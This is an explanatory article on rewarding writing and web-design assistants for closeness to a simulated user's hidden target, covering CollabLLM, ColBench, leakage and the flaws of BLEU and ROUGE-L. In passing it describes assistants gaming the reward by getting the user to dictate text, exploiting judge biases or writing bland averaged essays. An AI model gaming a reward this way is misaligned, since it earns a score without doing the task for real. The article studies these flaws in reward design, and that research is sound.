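# Rewarding writing and design assistants for closeness to a simulated user's hidden target

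## What the reward is and why a hidden target is used

Some AI assistants learn to write articles or build web pages by practising with another language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT) that plays the user. Before the conversation starts, researchers give this simulated user a finished article or web page and instruct it to act as someone who wants that result. The assistant never sees the finished piece. When the conversation ends, a program scores how closely the assistant's work resembles the finished piece, and that score is the assistant's reward. Researchers have trained assistants this way since about 2025, though the idea of steering a model towards a text that only a simulated user has dates to at least 2023.

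Suppose a simulated user asks an assistant for a web page for a neighbourhood bakery. The user has a target page that the assistant can't see, with a cream background, a navigation bar and a photograph of bread to the left of the text. The assistant's first version has a white background and the opening hours at the top. The user asks for a cream background and a navigation bar, and the assistant adds both. The user then asks for the photograph to go on the left, so the assistant moves it and declares the page finished. A program compares screenshots of the two pages and gives them a similarity score, perhaps 0.86, where identical pages would get 1. The score measures only how alike the pages look, so it doesn't take into account whether the assistant's page would help the bakery sell bread.

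The customer is a *simulated user*, the cream page is the *hidden target*, the assistant's last version is the *final product*, and 0.86 is the *similarity score*. The score is a *terminal reward* because it comes only once, after the last turn. Reinforcement learning uses this reward to train the assistant. The assistant has many such conversations, a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's internal numbers to make the replies in high-scoring conversations more probable. Nobody writes a model answer for any turn. If finding out about the colour tends to lead to better scores, the assistant will learn to do it more often.

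### The formula

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, wrote this reward in a general form. CollabLLM is a method for training assistants on whole conversations, and it covers mathematics and programming as well as documents. The part of its reward that measures success at the task is

R_ext(t, g) = S(Extract(t), y_g)

Here t is the whole conversation between user and assistant, and g is the user's goal, which the user has not fully stated. The reference solution for that goal, y_g, is the correct answer in a maths problem or a published article in a writing task. Extract(t) takes the final product from the conversation, and S scores it against y_g. For documents, S is BLEU, which is based on the share of the document's short word sequences that also occur in y_g.

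Extraction can require assembling the article from several messages before S can score it. In a writing conversation, for example, the assistant may draft an introduction in its second message, ask about tone in the third and rewrite one paragraph in the fourth. Other systems avoid this problem by having the assistant submit its work. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the assistant a "commit" action that submits the last draft the user saw.

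The step from g to y_g is more doubtful. Someone who wants an article about optimism would be content with many different articles, but the formula includes only one of them, y_g. An article that serves g well but is worded differently from y_g gets a low score. This matters a great deal for essays but hardly at all for maths problems, where all correct answers agree.

The reward can include more than the similarity score. Wu and colleagues add a rating of how engaging the assistant was and subtract a penalty that grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. Zeng and colleagues, whose system dates from October 2026, score documents by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts contain in the same order. They also subtract a penalty for the user's effort, but it is at most 0.01, while a perfect match with the hidden article scores 1.

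### The target as the hidden part of the state

The standard reinforcement learning model for problems in which the agent cannot see everything that matters is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process consists of states, actions that lead from one state to the next, and rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, possibly with some randomness. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state.

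*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to conversations. The state consists of the conversation so far, which the assistant can read, and the user's goal, which it cannot. An action is one complete reply. The user's next message comes from a probability distribution that depends on the conversation, the reply and the goal. After the last turn the assistant receives a single reward between 0 and 1, and it is trained to maximize the expected reward. There is no discount for time, so the same reward counts equally after six turns or two. In the writing task, the user's goal is a goal document, and the reward is again BLEU.

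*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same framing for ColBench, a set of programming and web design tasks in which an assistant works with a simulated user. The state includes the target itself, a hidden item c such as the reference web page. c enters the state with the opening request and stays the same throughout the conversation.

As described, the assistant can learn about the target only from the opening request and the user's replies. This gives it a reason to seek information, and the reason is stronger when misunderstanding the user lowers the score more. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two bakery pages fit the opening request equally well, one cream and one dark, and that a page built to match one scores 0.9 against it and 0.7 against the other. An assistant that guesses at once can expect 0.8, while one that first finds out which page the user has in mind gets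 0.9. Finding out therefore adds 0.1 to the expected score, so the reward encourages the assistant to consult the user without a rule telling it to. If the wrong page scored 0.88 instead of 0.7, finding out would add only 0.01, and training would do little to encourage it.

Wang and colleagues point to two difficulties with this framing. Users with the same goal may express it in very different ways, so the assistant has to infer the goal from noisy evidence. A single reward at the end also makes it hard to tell which turn led to it, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

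### Why the simulated user gets a finished product

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for supplying the simulated user with a finished page instead of just telling a language model to play, for example, a bakery owner. The first is that a simulated user that can see the reference can answer the assistant faithfully. Without one, the model would have to make up preferences as it went along, and it could easily ask for the color cream in the second turn and white in the fifth.

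The other reason given for using a reference is cost. A program can score the final product by its similarity to the reference, so no person has to look at it. To run ColBench, a researcher needs access to a language model and some Python packages that run code and display web pages. This is an advantage because the field uses scored conversations in bulk. ColBench has 10,000 training tasks for programming and 10,000 for web design.

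In the design task, Zhou and colleagues instruct the assistant that the user sees only an image of the drafted page and will not respond to questions in text. The assistant therefore has to find out what the user wants by showing a draft, and the user describes how it differs from the reference.

Zhou and colleagues concede that a real collaborator "might only have a general idea of the desired final product", but they consider a clear reference a reasonable assumption that makes the benchmark much more reliable. This is hard to fault as engineering, but it leaves out the fact that real customers change their minds when they see a draft. Wu and colleagues say their simulation imitates users with evolving needs, among other things, yet the target y_g stays fixed throughout the conversation. Suppose the assistant proposes an order form that the bakery's owner had never thought of. A real owner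 might be delighted, but a simulated user whose target page has no order form will probably ask the assistant to remove it, and the score is likely to fall if the form stays.

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, avoid this problem where they are available. ColBench has ten hidden tests for each programming task, and two programs without a line in common can pass all ten. Another option is to use a language model as a judge. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave two models each finished conversation and a summary of what the user wanted, then averaged their ratings from 0 to 10. Such a judge needs no finished product for comparison and could rate the order form highly. But it can also be wrong in ways that an assistant learns to exploit. Suh and colleagues warn that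 assistants can overfit to a judge's biases, and when Zhou and colleagues used a small model to judge individual replies, the length and format of a reply easily swayed its judgments. Nobody can write a unit test for an essay or a page layout, but measuring its similarity to a target gives a score without relying on a model's judgment, as long as somebody has already made the target.

### The origin: *Interactive Text Generation*

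An earlier version of the arrangement appears in *Interactive Text Generation* (Faltings, Galley and colleagues, 2023), four of whose authors later worked on CollabLLM. The paper sets up a game in which a model and a simulated user take turns editing a draft, starting from a blank document. Only the user knows the goal text, G. In each round the user compares the current draft with G, and the game ends if the similarity exceeds 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance. Otherwise the user changes a few words and passes the draft back, and the model writes a new version. A good model gets close to G in few rounds.

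This simulated user was an algorithm, not a language model playing a part, and it did not converse. It aligned the draft's words with those of G, using the language model BERT to match words of similar meaning. From this alignment it identified the single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the draft into G. It made only a few of these edits, starting with the most informative words, which in practice meant the rare ones. In some versions it also had to keep its edits next to words that already matched, because real users do not usually start by correcting the end of a text that has barely begun.

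The similarity score played no part in training the model. Faltings and colleagues used imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert. Their expert was trivial, since it was given the goal text, G, and output it. At each point in a game, training raised the probability that the model would produce G next by minimising −log π(G | S), where S is the history of drafts and π(G | S) is the probability the model gives to G given that history. In practice, the model's input included only the most recent drafts. The histories came from DAgger, a procedure that mixes drafts by the expert with drafts by the model and gradually phases the expert out. The model thus practised recovering from the kind of bad draft it would itself produce. Faltings and colleagues did define a reward that weighs the quality of the final text against the number of rounds, and they suggested reinforcement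 learning as a later step.

Faltings and colleagues' main experiment tested whether interaction helps when the amount of help stays the same. The goal texts were single sentences of fewer than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), taken from summaries of news articles. The simulated user could make six single-word edits. In the non-interactive condition, the model got all six at the start. In the interactive condition, it got two in each of three rounds and could rewrite the draft between rounds. They scored the results with BLEU and ROUGE, both computed on single words, and several other measures, including BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of text. Spreading the same six edits over three rounds raised BLEU by about 7 points and BLEURT by about 4.

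Human judges also more often found the interactive text closer in meaning to the target. Faltings and colleagues had five online workers compare the two outputs for each of 1,000 test cases. The workers chose the interactive text in 53.5% of judgements and the non-interactive text in 36.9%. The non-interactive text scored slightly higher on fluency, 44.0% to 40.9%, perhaps because repeated rewriting damages the text a little.

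The gain in meaning comes from letting the user choose later edits after seeing what the model has already got right. If the model sees "NASA" and guesses "spacecraft", the user can use the next edit for "Monday", which is much harder to guess. Faltings and colleagues describe the two conditions as giving the model the same amount of information. The number of edits is the same, but the interactive user's later edits tend to be more informative.

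Changing the simulated user's rules for choosing edits after training made little difference, with BLEU staying between 0.76 and 0.78 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Changing the rules during training mattered far more, and under one of them BLEU fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Faltings and colleagues present their results as robust across simulated users, which seems generous given that drop. All the rules were also variants of one algorithm.

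One of the sample games also shows what word overlap can miss. The target sentence reported that a Russian spacecraft, Progress 59, would re-enter the atmosphere within a week. The model's last draft mentioned the spacecraft, the re-entry and the Russian space agency, but it wrongly named Boeing as the owner.

In this game, nearly every insertion or substitution copies a word of the target into the draft. In later work that would count as *leakage*, meaning that the simulated user gives away the target's wording instead of describing what it wants. Here the copying was part of the game, and the equal limit on edits kept the comparison fair. CollabLLM and ColBench replaced the edits with conversation about whole articles and web pages. A simulated user that talks freely has no six-word limit, so how much of the target it gives away depends on its instructions and how well it follows them.

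## Choosing the target and briefing the simulated user

### The articles and the web pages

Writing a new target for every training task would be slow, so researchers use existing articles and pages. Wu and colleagues took theirs from Medium, a website where anyone can publish, and named the task MediumDocEdit-Chat. They sampled 100 articles as targets for testing. For training, they generated 500 conversations, averaging 4.6 turns, in which GPT-4o played the assistant and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the user.

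Later writing systems also use Medium articles. Wang and colleagues use 500 of them, and Zeng and colleagues take their requests and articles from the data that Wu and colleagues released, with 500 tasks for training and 117 for testing. The three studies are therefore less independent than they look, because a method that happens to suit Medium articles will do well in all of them.

ColBench's web pages come from WebSight, a synthetic collection written by language models, so none were made for a real business. Zhou and colleagues set aside 500 pages for testing and inspected those tasks by hand. A typical solution is about 100 lines of HTML, the code that describes a web page.

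The assistant starts with a short description of the page that leaves out most of the layout and colours. In one test task, the user asks for a creative agency page with a diagonal grid pattern, a logo in the top left corner, a prominent button and a bright, bold palette. The simulated user later describes the hidden page as having a light grey background and a purple header. The user's comments on the first two drafts never mention a grid, perhaps because the hidden page has none. If so, building the requested grid would make the assistant's page less like the target.

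Zhou and colleagues also tell the assistant that the page must look exactly as the user wants and that it has ten rounds to get there. It must use the same stock photograph for every image, changing only the width and height. They warn it that conversational efficiency counts too, although the reward depends only on similarity.

In the writing tasks, the opening request can be very short. Wu and colleagues have the simulated user write it, and their example of a good request is "Please generate an essay on climate change", which doesn't specify a length, period or references. Zeng and colleagues use the first user message from the released conversations, so every assistant they compare starts from the same words. They also tell the assistant that only the user knows the facts, names, numbers, tone and length. Wang and colleagues give the assistant only general advice, such as asking for clarification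 when a request is unclear.

### What the simulated user knows and may tell

Wu and colleagues give the simulated user the goal document and, optionally, a full description of the writing task. The document represents what would satisfy the user, including its length, structure and style. At each turn, the model playing the user first notes what the assistant has produced so far and how it differs from the goal document, then writes the user's message.

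The instructions describe a person who wants to make little effort. Early requests should be vague or incomplete. The simulated user should sometimes make mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge" or giving the year 2099 instead of 2009, and should mention personal preferences. It must not copy the goal document.

Some of these instructions can make the simulated user ask for things that conflict with the target. One of the suggested preferences is for short answers in bullet points. If the user adopts it while its goal document is an essay in long paragraphs, an assistant that obeys will match the target less well than one that ignores the request. An assistant that copies the user's wrong year will also match the target less well, but this penalty is useful because a good assistant should question the year 2099.

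Wang and colleagues give their simulated user nearly the same instructions but only a summary of the article, while BLEU still compares the final draft with the full article. The user therefore cannot check a draft against the text that determines its score, and may be satisfied with one that scores badly.

This also limits what any conversation can teach the assistant. Let D be the article, s its summary and C the conversation. The user's messages depend on D only through s, so

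I(D; C) ≤ I(D; s)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The conversation can't carry more information about the article than the summary does, unless one of the models already knows the article from its own training data. Suppose an article on optimism opens with a story about the author's grandmother, and the summary calls it a personal essay on staying hopeful. No question will bring out the grandmother. What the assistant can still learn, over many training conversations, is how long Medium articles tend to be and what sort of phrases they contain. That may raise its score without helping it understand any particular user.

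Zeng and colleagues also hide the article from the simulated user and use it only for scoring. The user gets a set of "author's notes" and a target length in words. It answers only the assistant's latest question and reveals the minimum needed, such as a name or a number. When shown a draft, it names the most important thing that is wrong or missing. Its replies are limited to two sentences and 400 characters. If the notes don't answer a question, the user says that it doesn't mind or leaves the choice to the assistant. This is faithful to the notes, but the article may well contain a particular answer, and the assistant's score then depends on guessing it.

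ColBench's web design user only compares images, so it can notice a misplaced photograph that no question would have uncovered, but it can't explain who the page is for. Even a trained assistant may not adapt fully to such a user. In the creative agency conversation, the trained assistant began by asking about the agency's name, its logo, the button, the colours and the pages to include. The user answered none of these questions and instead compared the two images.

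| System | What the simulated user has | What it may tell | What the assistant can't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The article and, optionally, a description of the task | Anything short of copying, vaguely at first | Nothing is out of reach in principle |
| Wang and colleagues | A summary of the article | The same | Details missing from the summary |
| Zeng and colleagues | Author's notes and a target length | A brief answer to each question, or one fault per draft | Details missing from the notes |
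| Zhou and colleagues, web design | Screenshots of the draft and the reference page | How the two differ | The page's purpose and the reasons for its design |

A good strategy in one system can therefore be useless in another. The simulated user in Zeng and colleagues' system directly reveals a fact when asked a well-chosen question. In ColBench, the assistant can learn a fact only by showing the user a draft, for instance a design with a dark background to see whether the user objects.

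### Leakage

A simulated user that has the target can also give too much of it away. If it dictates the article's first paragraph, the assistant can copy the paragraph and score well on it without understanding anything. Training would then teach the assistant to ask for dictation. That habit would be useless with real customers, who would not need an assistant if they already had the finished article.

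Leakage has some visible signs. The user may use phrases or exact names that it could only have read in the target, or it may talk about the target as an object. For example, the ColBench user in the creative agency conversation refers to "the ground truth design" and "the agent-provided image", which no customer would do. These phrases reveal nothing about the page itself, but they show that the model is comparing two files instead of playing a customer. A sudden jump in similarity after one long reply would be another sign.

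ColBench's programming task shows how much disclosure can vary even when the target stays the same. The hidden program decides whether a government should recognise a tribe, and one condition is an ancestry ratio of at least 0.25. Zhou and colleagues print three conversations about it:

- With an untrained Llama model as the assistant, the user gives the figure of 25% when asked how the ratio is defined.
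- With GPT-4o as the assistant, the user gives 0.25 and also the exact labels that the program uses, such as "ancestral_certificate".
- With the trained assistant, the user repeatedly says that it isn't sure of the proportion, although the number is in the code it has been given.

The assistants asked different questions, which explains part of this. But the third user claimed not to know the ratio when asked directly, so some of the difference between a high and a low reward comes from the simulated user's inconsistency. Three conversations are too few to tell how common this is. In Sketch2Code, a benchmark for turning hand-drawn sketches into web pages, 8.3% of the simulated user's answers leaked.

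The usual defence is to forbid the simulated user from copying, as all three writing systems do. This is easy to do, but it relies on a language model following an instruction that conflicts with its tendency to be helpful. Withholding the article is more reliable. The simulated users in Wang and colleagues and in Zeng and colleagues can't quote sentences they have never seen, though they can still recite the summary or the notes. ColBench's web design user works from images, so it can't paste the page's code, but it can repeat the text on the page.

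The instruction to reveal the minimum seems to restrict the simulated user more than the limit on length does. In the system of Zeng and colleagues, the user can send at most five replies of 400 characters each after the opening request. That allows 2,000 characters, or more than 300 words, which is enough to dictate much of a short article, but the replies to their trained assistant totaled about 87 tokens per writing conversation.

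At the scoring stage, Wang and colleagues instruct the language model that extracts the final document to leave out any content or facts the user provided. This stops the assistant from earning reward by repeating what the user dictated. Taken literally, though, the instruction also removes facts the assistant is supposed to draw out of the user. If the assistant asks when the bakery opened and the user says 1987, the extractor should delete that year from the article. In practice the extractor will presumably keep it, but then the reward depends on how loosely the model interprets the instruction.

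### Simulated users that make the task too easy

A simulated user that never quotes the target can still be unrealistically helpful. Developers train language models to be clear and cooperative assistants, and the models tend to stay that way when they play the user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) measured the effect on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the user.

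Weaker models erred in the other direction, with two small general-purpose models lowering the success rate by about 15 and 16 percentage points compared with real users. Models trained specifically to simulate users all came within 10.3 points of the human figure. These results are from customer service and can't be carried over to essays or web pages, but they show that changing the simulated user can change a result by more than 30 points with the same assistant.

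Instructing a model to be difficult is not a simple fix. Phan and colleagues cite *RealUserSim*, a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that models exaggerate behaviour when given hand-written instructions about it, and that the result depends on the model. Instructions to be vague and make occasional mistakes therefore call for caution, because one model may misspell a word now and then while another may exaggerate both traits throughout.

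A related worry is that simulated users accept poor work. Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence from mathematics, where the user has the correct answer. They wrote rules that classify the user's replies as satisfied or dissatisfied by their wording, and applied them to 35,159 replies. The rules classified 95.6% of replies to wrong answers as dissatisfied, so the user accepted few of them. They also classified 19.6% of replies to correct answers as dissatisfied. Both figures include errors by the rules as well as by the user, and the researchers built the rules from the same replies. Writing has no correct answer to check a draft against. For writing tasks, the user is instructed to name a fault in every draft, which prevents easy acceptance but doesn't allow for a draft that needs no changes.

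Phan and colleagues tried to build a more realistic user by training one, in three stages. First, their model learned to predict what people say next in 21.2 million examples from human conversations. It then trained on 2,155 conversations whose users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for showing 13 kinds of behaviour found in those conversations. For this part the reward was

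r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5.0

Here e measures whether the behaviour occurs, p whether it comes at a fitting moment, n whether it sounds natural, and c whether it agrees with the facts of the scenario. The reward halves if the model describes the behaviour instead of showing it.

These weights suit a study of difficult customers better than training against a hidden target, where a simulated user that misdescribes the target does more damage than one that is unnaturally polite. Consistency with the facts counts for only a tenth of the reward, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high total does not guarantee that the user respects every constraint.

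Assistants trained with their simulator averaged 29.54 across eight environments, compared with 26.10 for assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held with each of nine simulated users that weren't used in training. Because all nine were models, the result shows that the assistants can work with unfamiliar models, but not how they would do with people.

### Ending the conversation and extracting the final product

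How easily the simulated user is satisfied matters most if it decides when to end the conversation. Wu and colleagues let the user do so when it believes it has reached its goal or thinks the assistant can't help further. Wang and colleagues do the same, with a limit of five turns. An easily pleased user then ends the conversation too early, before the assistant can improve the final product.

In the other two systems, the assistant decides when to stop. In ColBench, it has at most ten rounds and ends the conversation by writing "I WANT TO ANSWER:" before its solution. In Zeng and colleagues' system, it has six rounds to commit to a draft. The assistant has to learn when to stop, so the reward must encourage stopping. When Zeng and colleagues removed their small penalty for the user's effort, every writing conversation ran to the limit.

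Submission also determines what is scored. Systems without it have to extract the document from the conversation. Wang and colleagues use a language model as the extractor, which reads the whole conversation and assembles a single document from the latest version of each part. If the assistant only asked questions, the extractor returns an empty string, which gets no reward.

The extractor may drop a paragraph that the assistant wrote early on or keep two versions of the same one. It may also smooth the transitions between passages, which gives the assistant credit for editing it did not do. Having the assistant submit the document avoids these errors, but the assistant then has to produce a complete document even when the user asked for one changed sentence.

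### One finished work in mind

All these arrangements assume that the user wants one particular finished work. Other essays that would have served equally well get lower scores, and the reward can also favour blandness. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an essay could follow any of three equally good plans, and that the assistant cannot find out which one the target follows. An essay that commits to one plan scores 0.5 if the target follows the same plan and 0.2 if not, so its expected score is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.3. A vague essay that borrows a little from each plan scores 0.35 whichever plan the target follows. The assistant does best by writing the vague essay, even if every reader would prefer an essay that commits to any one of the plans.

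If the user can reveal the plan in conversation, this incentive disappears, because an assistant that learns the plan can expect 0.5. The pressure towards a safe average therefore applies mainly to details the user can't or won't disclose, and there are more of these when the user has only a summary of the target.

The assumption penalises corrections as well as additions such as the bakery's order form. Medium articles contain errors, and an assistant that gets a date right where the target has it wrong scores lower. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the reward treats the article as the correct answer when it is only what one author published.

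The most fundamental problem concerns people who don't yet know what they want. Wu and colleagues start from the observation that users sometimes begin a conversation with an imprecise understanding of their own needs, but their simulated user knows exactly what it wants and is reluctant to say so. The assistant's job is then to draw out a decision the user has already made. A person who hasn't decided may need suggestions, examples and a chance to change course, but the similarity score rewards a suggestion only if it brings the draft closer to the target.

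Wu and colleagues allowed for this when they tested their assistant with people. Participants jotted down rough ideas beforehand, and the instructions told them not to worry if the discussion didn't go as they had planned. One participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of". An assistant trained against fixed targets can evidently still give people new ideas, though this may be due to the part of the reward that rates engagement.

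More realistic simulated users would make the conflict sharper. In the human conversations that Phan and colleagues analysed, the most common of the 13 behaviours was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated (40.7% of instances), which a hidden target represents well. The next most common (13.4%) was adding or tightening requirements after the assistant had made progress. If a simulated user did this while the target stayed the same, an assistant could lose reward by following the new requirements.

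Zhou and colleagues accept that a clear reference is unrealistic but defend it as reliable. This defence is strong for scoring, since the same page always gets the same score, but weaker for the simulation. In the creative agency conversation, the user has the reference page in view but contradicts itself. It says that the text is centred, then aligned to the right, then centred again, and describes the text as purple in one reply and blue in the next. A reference still has an advantage over letting the user invent its preferences, but only if researchers check the user's answers against it.

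The assumption also fits some real work well, such as when a company wants a new page to match its existing site or an author wants a lost document reconstructed. It fits least well when the customer hopes the assistant will come up with ideas of its own.

A partial remedy would be to give each task several targets, y₁ to yₖ, and score the final product y against the closest:

R = max S(y, yᵢ), taken over i = 1, …, k

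In the example of the three plans, an essay that commits to any one of them would now score 0.5 and the vague essay only 0.35, which removes the incentive to be bland. Averaging the three scores would keep that incentive, because the committed essay would again get 0.3. The idea has a precedent in machine translation, where researchers often compare one output with several human translations.

None of the four systems does this, and somebody would have to write the extra articles or pages. If a language model wrote them, the reward would favour the kinds of alternatives that model tends to produce. The simulated user would also need a new brief, because a user that has seen only one of the targets will steer the assistant away from the others. Even a larger set of targets would contain only works that someone thought of before the conversation began.

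## Scoring a document by its overlap with the target

Wu and colleagues score the final document with BLEU, as do Wang and colleagues, while Zeng and colleagues use ROUGE-L. Both metrics count words that the document shares with the hidden target. They don't measure what the words mean, so a false sentence can score far above a true one.

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the precision pₙ, the share of n-grams in the candidate (the text under evaluation) that also occur in the target. An n-gram counts as a match at most as often as it occurs in the target, so repeating one matching word doesn't help.

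The four precisions go into one formula:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the precisions. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero whenever one of them is zero. BP is the brevity penalty, which depends on the number of words in the candidate, c, and in the target, r:

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Precision alone would favour very short texts. If the target is "The bakery opens at six every morning except Monday" and the candidate is "The bakery opens at", every n-gram in the candidate matches and all four precisions are 1. BLEU's brevity penalty, exp(1 − 9/4), lowers the score to 0.29. Researchers often multiply BLEU by 100, which would give 29.

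### ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for evaluating summaries. Its variant ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order. Other words may stand between them. If this list has L words, then

precision P = L/c, recall R = L/r

F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2L/(c + r)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a text needs both to be high to score well. ROUGE-L penalizes short texts less than BLEU does. The four-word candidate has L = 4 and scores 8/13, or 0.62.

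### A worked example

Take the full sentence about the bakery as the target and compare two candidates:

- Target: "The bakery opens at six every morning except Monday"
- Candidate A: "The bakery opens at nine every morning except Sunday"
- Candidate B: "Apart from Mondays, we start serving at 6 a.m. daily"

B gets both facts right, and A gets both wrong. A customer who trusted A would come three hours late on most days and find the door locked on Monday. The counts below ignore capitals and punctuation and treat "a.m." as one word.

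| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 7 of 9 | 1 of 10 |
| Matching pairs | 5 of 8 | 0 of 9 |
| Matching triples | 3 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Matching runs of four | 1 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.43 | 0 |
| Longest common subsequence | 7 words | 1 word |
| ROUGE-L | 0.78 | 0.11 |

For A, the product of the precisions is 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7 × 1/6 = 0.035, and its fourth root is 0.43. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty. The two wrong words out of nine lower A's BLEU more than its ROUGE-L because each one also prevents a match for every two-, three- and four-word sequence that contains it.

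The only word B shares with the target is "at", because the program counts "6" and "six" as different words, and does the same with "Mondays" and "Monday". That match gives B a ROUGE-L of 2/19, but its BLEU is zero because no pair of adjacent words matches.

Word order also affects the score. Candidate C, "Except Monday, the bakery opens at six every morning", uses exactly the target's words and is true. Its longest common subsequence with the target is the seven words from "the" to "morning", so its ROUGE-L is 0.78, the same as A's. BLEU does better here and gives C 0.80, since moving two words to the front breaks few of the short runs.

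### Comparing meanings with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a language model computes for a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. One way to compare a draft with the target is to compute a single vector for each, u and v, and take their cosine:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

This is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

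BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, compares the texts word by word instead. A model computes a vector for each word (or piece of a word) in its context. Each word in the candidate then pairs with the most similar word in the target, and the average of these similarities is the precision:

P = (1/c) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of the candidate's i-th word and yⱼ is the vector of the target's j-th word. Recall starts from the target's words instead, and the final score is again F1.

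Either method would probably raise B's score a lot, because "6" is close in meaning to "six" and "apart from" to "except", but would probably not lower A's score much. Seven of A's nine words are identical to the target's, and the other two are close matches because "nine" and "six" occur in the same kinds of sentences, as do "Sunday" and "Monday". A might therefore still beat B. The problem is worse when a single vector represents a long article, because one wrong opening time is a tiny part of the content it summarises.

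To separate A from B reliably, a program would have to check the facts, for example by asking a language model to find in each text when the bakery opens and on which day it closes. Both answers from B would be correct, and neither from A would be. But then the reward would depend on a model's judgement. None of the three writing systems uses embeddings or fact checks as its similarity score.

### What overlap rewards and what it misses

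The same formulas explain how whole articles fare.

| Feature of the draft | Effect on the score | Reason in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Names and phrases from the target | Raises it | Each match adds to the precisions and may lengthen the common subsequence |
| Length close to the target's | Raises it | The brevity penalty hits short drafts in BLEU; c + r in ROUGE-L's denominator limits both short and long ones |
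| The same genre | Raises it | Articles of one kind share common words and stock phrases |
| The same order | Raises ROUGE-L a lot, BLEU a little | The common subsequence has to keep the order throughout, while n-grams cover at most four words |
| A false name or number | Lowers it slightly | A wrong fact costs no more than any other unmatched word |
| A sound argument | No direct effect | No term in either formula relates one claim to another |
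| Paraphrase | Lowers it | Only identical words match |
| A better structure | Lowers ROUGE-L a lot, BLEU hardly at all | Passages that move drop out of the common subsequence |

Suppose an assistant reproduced an 800-word article perfectly except that it left out the word "not" in the central sentence. The draft would argue the opposite of the article, but its BLEU would be about 0.997. If the assistant instead kept every word but swapped the article's two halves, BLEU would be about 0.998, because only the few n-grams that span the join would change. ROUGE-L would fall to roughly 0.5, because the longest common subsequence could include only one of the halves. A reward based on ROUGE-L would therefore discourage restructuring much more than one based on BLEU.

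Length can affect the score more than anything else the assistant finds out from the user. If the target has 1,000 words and the draft has 250, ROUGE-L can't exceed 500/1,250, or 0.40, even if every word in the draft is in the right place. BLEU's brevity penalty limits its score to exp(1 − 4), or about 0.05. An assistant that learns to ask about length, or learns how long these articles usually are, will therefore score much higher. Some reward for this is reasonable, because people care how long their documents are, but few would think this draft should lose 95% of its score for being too short.

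Shared names similarly affect which questions are worth asking. If the baker's name occurs ten times in the hidden article, an assistant that asks for it can gain ten matching words, plus some of the phrases around them. Asking why she became a baker may improve the article more, but the answer raises the score only if the draft uses the target's words. I therefore expect assistants trained on this reward to ask for names and fixed expressions before reasons.

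### Why published scores cannot be compared

Although all three writing systems use Medium articles, their untrained assistants start from very different scores.

| | Untrained score | Assistant | Simulated user | Assistant's output per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | BLEU 32.2 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini, with the article | About 2,490 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | BLEU 25.0 | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B, with a summary | About 2,400 tokens |
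| Zeng and colleagues | ROUGE-L 13.7 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with notes and a target length | About 259 tokens |

The scores don't show that Zeng and colleagues' assistant writes worst, because ROUGE-L and BLEU are different scales. Candidate A, for example, scores 0.78 on one and 0.43 on the other. The untrained assistant also submitted its first document in every conversation, so it never heard from the user after the opening request. Its documents were short too, which limited how high they could score.

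The assistants behind the two BLEU figures differ in size, and the simulated users differ in what they have read, so the figures are less comparable than they look. Wang and colleagues also have the extractor leave out anything the user supplied, which can remove words that match the target. When Wu and colleagues told the same untrained model to ask clarifying questions and be proactive, its BLEU rose from 32.2 to 35.0, so a difference of a few points between two studies could come from the prompt alone.

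A BLEU score also depends on the program that computes it, which first has to divide the text into words (tokenisation). Candidate C scored 0.80 above because the count ignored capitals and punctuation. If the program splits the sentence only at spaces and keeps capitals and punctuation, "Monday," with its comma no longer matches "Monday", "the" no longer matches "The", and "Except" no longer matches "except". C then scores 0.59. Hugging Face, a company that hosts widely used AI software, supplies BLEU code with a tokeniser called 13a, which separates punctuation from words. Other programs leave tokenisation to the researcher.

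Programs also differ in how they treat an n-gram length with no matches. By default NLTK, a Python library for processing language, returns a BLEU of 0 in that case, as in the table for candidate B. Smoothing avoids the zero by adjusting the counts, for example by adding 1 to both the matches and the total for pairs, triples and runs of four. B's precisions then become 1/10, 1/10, 1/9 and 1/8, and its BLEU rises from 0 to 0.11, while A's rises from 0.43 to 0.52. Smoothing can matter for very short drafts, but it matters less for whole articles because they nearly always share some run of four words with the target.

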